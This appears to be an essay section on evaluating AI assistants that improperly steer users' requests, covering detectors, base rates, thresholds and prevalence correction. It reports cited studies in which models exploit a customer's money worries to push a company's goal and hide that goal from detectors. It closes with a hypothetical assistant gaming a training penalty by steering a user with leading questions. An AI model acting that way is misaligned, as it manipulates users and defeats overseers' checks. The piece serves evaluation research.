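| Disclosure of interests | The assistant says who is paying | An interest is hidden | The transcript may not reveal that an interest exists |
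| Who benefits | Mainly the user | Mainly the company, at the user's expense | Good products benefit both |
| Persistence | The user still wants the change after a period without reminders | The wish disappears when the reminders stop | Manipulation can last, and some useful wishes are brief |

An assistant repeating a suggestion after the user has said "no" is probably the most useful evidence in a log, because the evaluator doesn't have to infer anything else about what the user wanted. But plain refusals were rare in the WildChat sample described earlier, so most conversations will probably lack this evidence.

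The user's earlier words are useful evidence when they exist, but an evaluator can infer little from their absence. An earlier refusal should count for more than an earlier hint of interest, because if someone wrote last week that they were happy with their job, the evaluator can compare that definite statement with today's resignation letter. Whether the user keeps wanting the same thing is the best evidence about the wish itself, but it takes weeks to collect and doesn't show that the assistant acted properly.

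Finding a hidden interest is harder than it sounds. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. The researchers recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other. Fourteen did so. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Before that instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trial answers. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

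Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Detectors trained for the task were right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained detectors missed more exploitative replies when customers mentioned a vulnerability than when they mentioned its opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words; "I know money is tight", for example, may come before good or bad advice.

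Detectors were only slightly better than chance at telling whether a company had set the goal when the model had instructions to hide it. They scored 61 on open models and 53 on closed ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two human annotators correctly judged 56% and 66% of a small sample. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals raised their score on closed models to 84, but an evaluator may not have such examples. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register their commercial goals so that evaluators can look them up. An evaluator with access to the model could also copy the first step of their experiment by removing the company's instructions and checking whether the assistant still makes the same suggestion.

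These tests used single replies and a choice between two options that the customer had already named. It may well be harder to detect an interest behind an idea that the user never raised and the assistant introduces over several turns.

### Base rates

Even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong about most of the requests it flags if improper seeding is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 requests for change are improperly seeded, and a detector catches 80% of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). It would flag 160 improperly seeded requests and 490 legitimate ones.

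| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improperly seeded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flags, 160 are right, or 24.6%. The general formula for this share, called precision, is:

*precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))*

If only 0.2% of requests were improperly seeded, the same detector would be right about just 3% of its flags.

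The invented detector is no worse than the real ones in *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), which tested them on ten kinds of covert influence, such as hidden advertising and emotional manipulation. When GPT-4.1 was told which kind to look for, it missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of clean replies. At a base rate of 2%, about 15% of its flags would be right. When it wasn't told, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%, so only about 8% of its flags would be right at the same base rate. OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged only 3% of clean replies but missed 52% of cases.

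All of these models are old now. Still, without instructions on what to look for, the newest, GPT-5.4, made fewer false accusations than GPT-4.1 but missed more real cases. The test was also fairly easy, since any manipulation was open and confined to a single turn. Srivastav and colleagues note that outside the laboratory the line between helpful persuasion and manipulation depends on the user and the situation, so the right answer isn't always clear.

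#### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give each request a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold for flagging it. These invented thresholds all apply to the same 10,000 requests.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 190 | 1,960 | 10 | 9% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 40 | 25% |
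| High | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 49 | 100 | 67% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. At the middle threshold there are about three wrong flags for each correct one, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a correct flag does at least three times as much good as a wrong one does harm. That may be true if a flag sends the conversation to a researcher, but is unlikely if it blocks the user's request. Jiang and colleagues recommend a lower threshold or human review for customers who mention distress or money worries, because detectors miss more exploitation in those cases. The lower threshold would also flag more of the sympathetic replies that these customers need.

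#### Human review

Human reviewers could remove many of the wrong flags. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, 144 correct and 49 wrong flags would remain, and precision would rise to 75%. This assumes the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the detector's, but both rely on the same transcript and lack the same information, so the gain would probably be smaller.

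Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop checking carefully. Hospital software that warns about prescriptions has had this problem for years. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts at one American hospital and found that prescribers had overridden 98.9% of them. Many overrides were probably correct, since the patient had received the drug before in 70% of cases. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors told the researchers that they often expected the false alarms and gave a meaningless reason for dismissing them.

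Doctors at a Saudi hospital showed the same pattern, overriding 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). An evaluator of a seeding detector could mix conversations with known answers into the flagged ones to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and add some unflagged conversations to find out what the detector misses.

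### Rates for models instead of verdicts on users

With precision of 25%, nobody should tell Mara that her request wasn't really hers. The same detector can still give a good estimate of how often an assistant seeds requests improperly, if the evaluator knows its error rates. The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, is:

*true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

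Here it gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%, although three-quarters of the individual flags are wrong.

When cases are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the evaluator assumed a rate of 5%, the estimate would be 3.3% if the true rate were 6%, and 0.7% if it were 4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem when it measures how often users see prohibited content. Staff monitor the false-positive rate at least as closely as the share of violations missed, and measure both on samples drawn in the same way as the main one. They apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the seeding example, the false-positive rate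 is more than three-quarters of the measured rate, so the uncorrected figure of 6.5% would be badly misleading.

A low rate of flags can mislead too. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer-transaction agents, warns that when a judge with low sensitivity reports no problems, its result can't set an upper limit on the true rate. Setting that limit requires independent human labels.

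Comparisons between assistants can also mislead when the detector's false-positive rate differs between them. Suppose two assistants each improperly seed 2% of requests, but the first gives much more legitimate advice. More of its good conversations resemble seeding, so the false-positive rate is 8% for the first assistant and 5% for the second. The detector would flag 9.4% of the first assistant's requests and 6.5% of the second's. If the evaluator corrected both figures using the 5% rate, the first assistant would appear to seed 5.9% of requests, almost three times the true figure.

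The evaluator therefore needs human-labelled conversations from each assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each group separately reduced a measured difference from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The main comparison rating gave a difference of 7.0 points, so the correction was itself uncertain.

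### The cost of penalising initiative

A company could avoid all this by penalising its assistant in training for every assistant-first request. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 requests are assistant-first, including 180 of the 200 improper ones. The company would then penalise 2,820 legitimate requests along with the 180 improper ones, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1.

Some of the lost suggestions would be warnings, which assistants already give too rarely. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on everyday requests that conflicted with a time limit from earlier in the conversation. In one test, a patient due for sedation could drink clear fluids only until two hours before arrival. When the patient asked after the cut-off whether to drink a bottle of water in gulps or sips, Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

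On average, the models pointed out the problem in 30.5% of such cases and gave a false warning in 1.95% of cases where the action was allowed. When they lacked the timing information they needed, they asked for it 3.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5 caught far more violations than the rest, 84.9%, but also had the highest rate of false warnings, 6.98%. A penalty on unrequested suggestions would discourage the replies that made Claude Opus 5 safer.

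Too much initiative is also a problem. In Pei and colleagues' study, 72.88% of the best model's responses were acceptable, and 61.2% of all rejected responses came too early or went too far. One version of Qwen almost never held back, so annotators never faulted it for failing to act, but they accepted only 55.13% of its responses. The annotators had similar backgrounds, and Pei and colleagues caution that people can disagree about whether borderline help is useful or intrusive.

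The two studies covered different situations, but together they suggest that assistants can speak up too rarely about safety and too readily about everyday plans. Rewarding or penalising all initiative would reduce one problem and worsen the other. Penalising assistants for repeating a refused suggestion without a new reason, hiding a commercial interest or making a false claim would not discourage the drug warning.

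A penalty based on who first mentioned an idea would also be easy to get around. An assistant could learn to ask Mara how she felt about the email, then why she had apologised, then what she wished she had said, until she typed the word "assertive" herself. The idea would count as hers in a first-mention trace, and the assistant would avoid the penalty even though it had steered her more than the original remark did.
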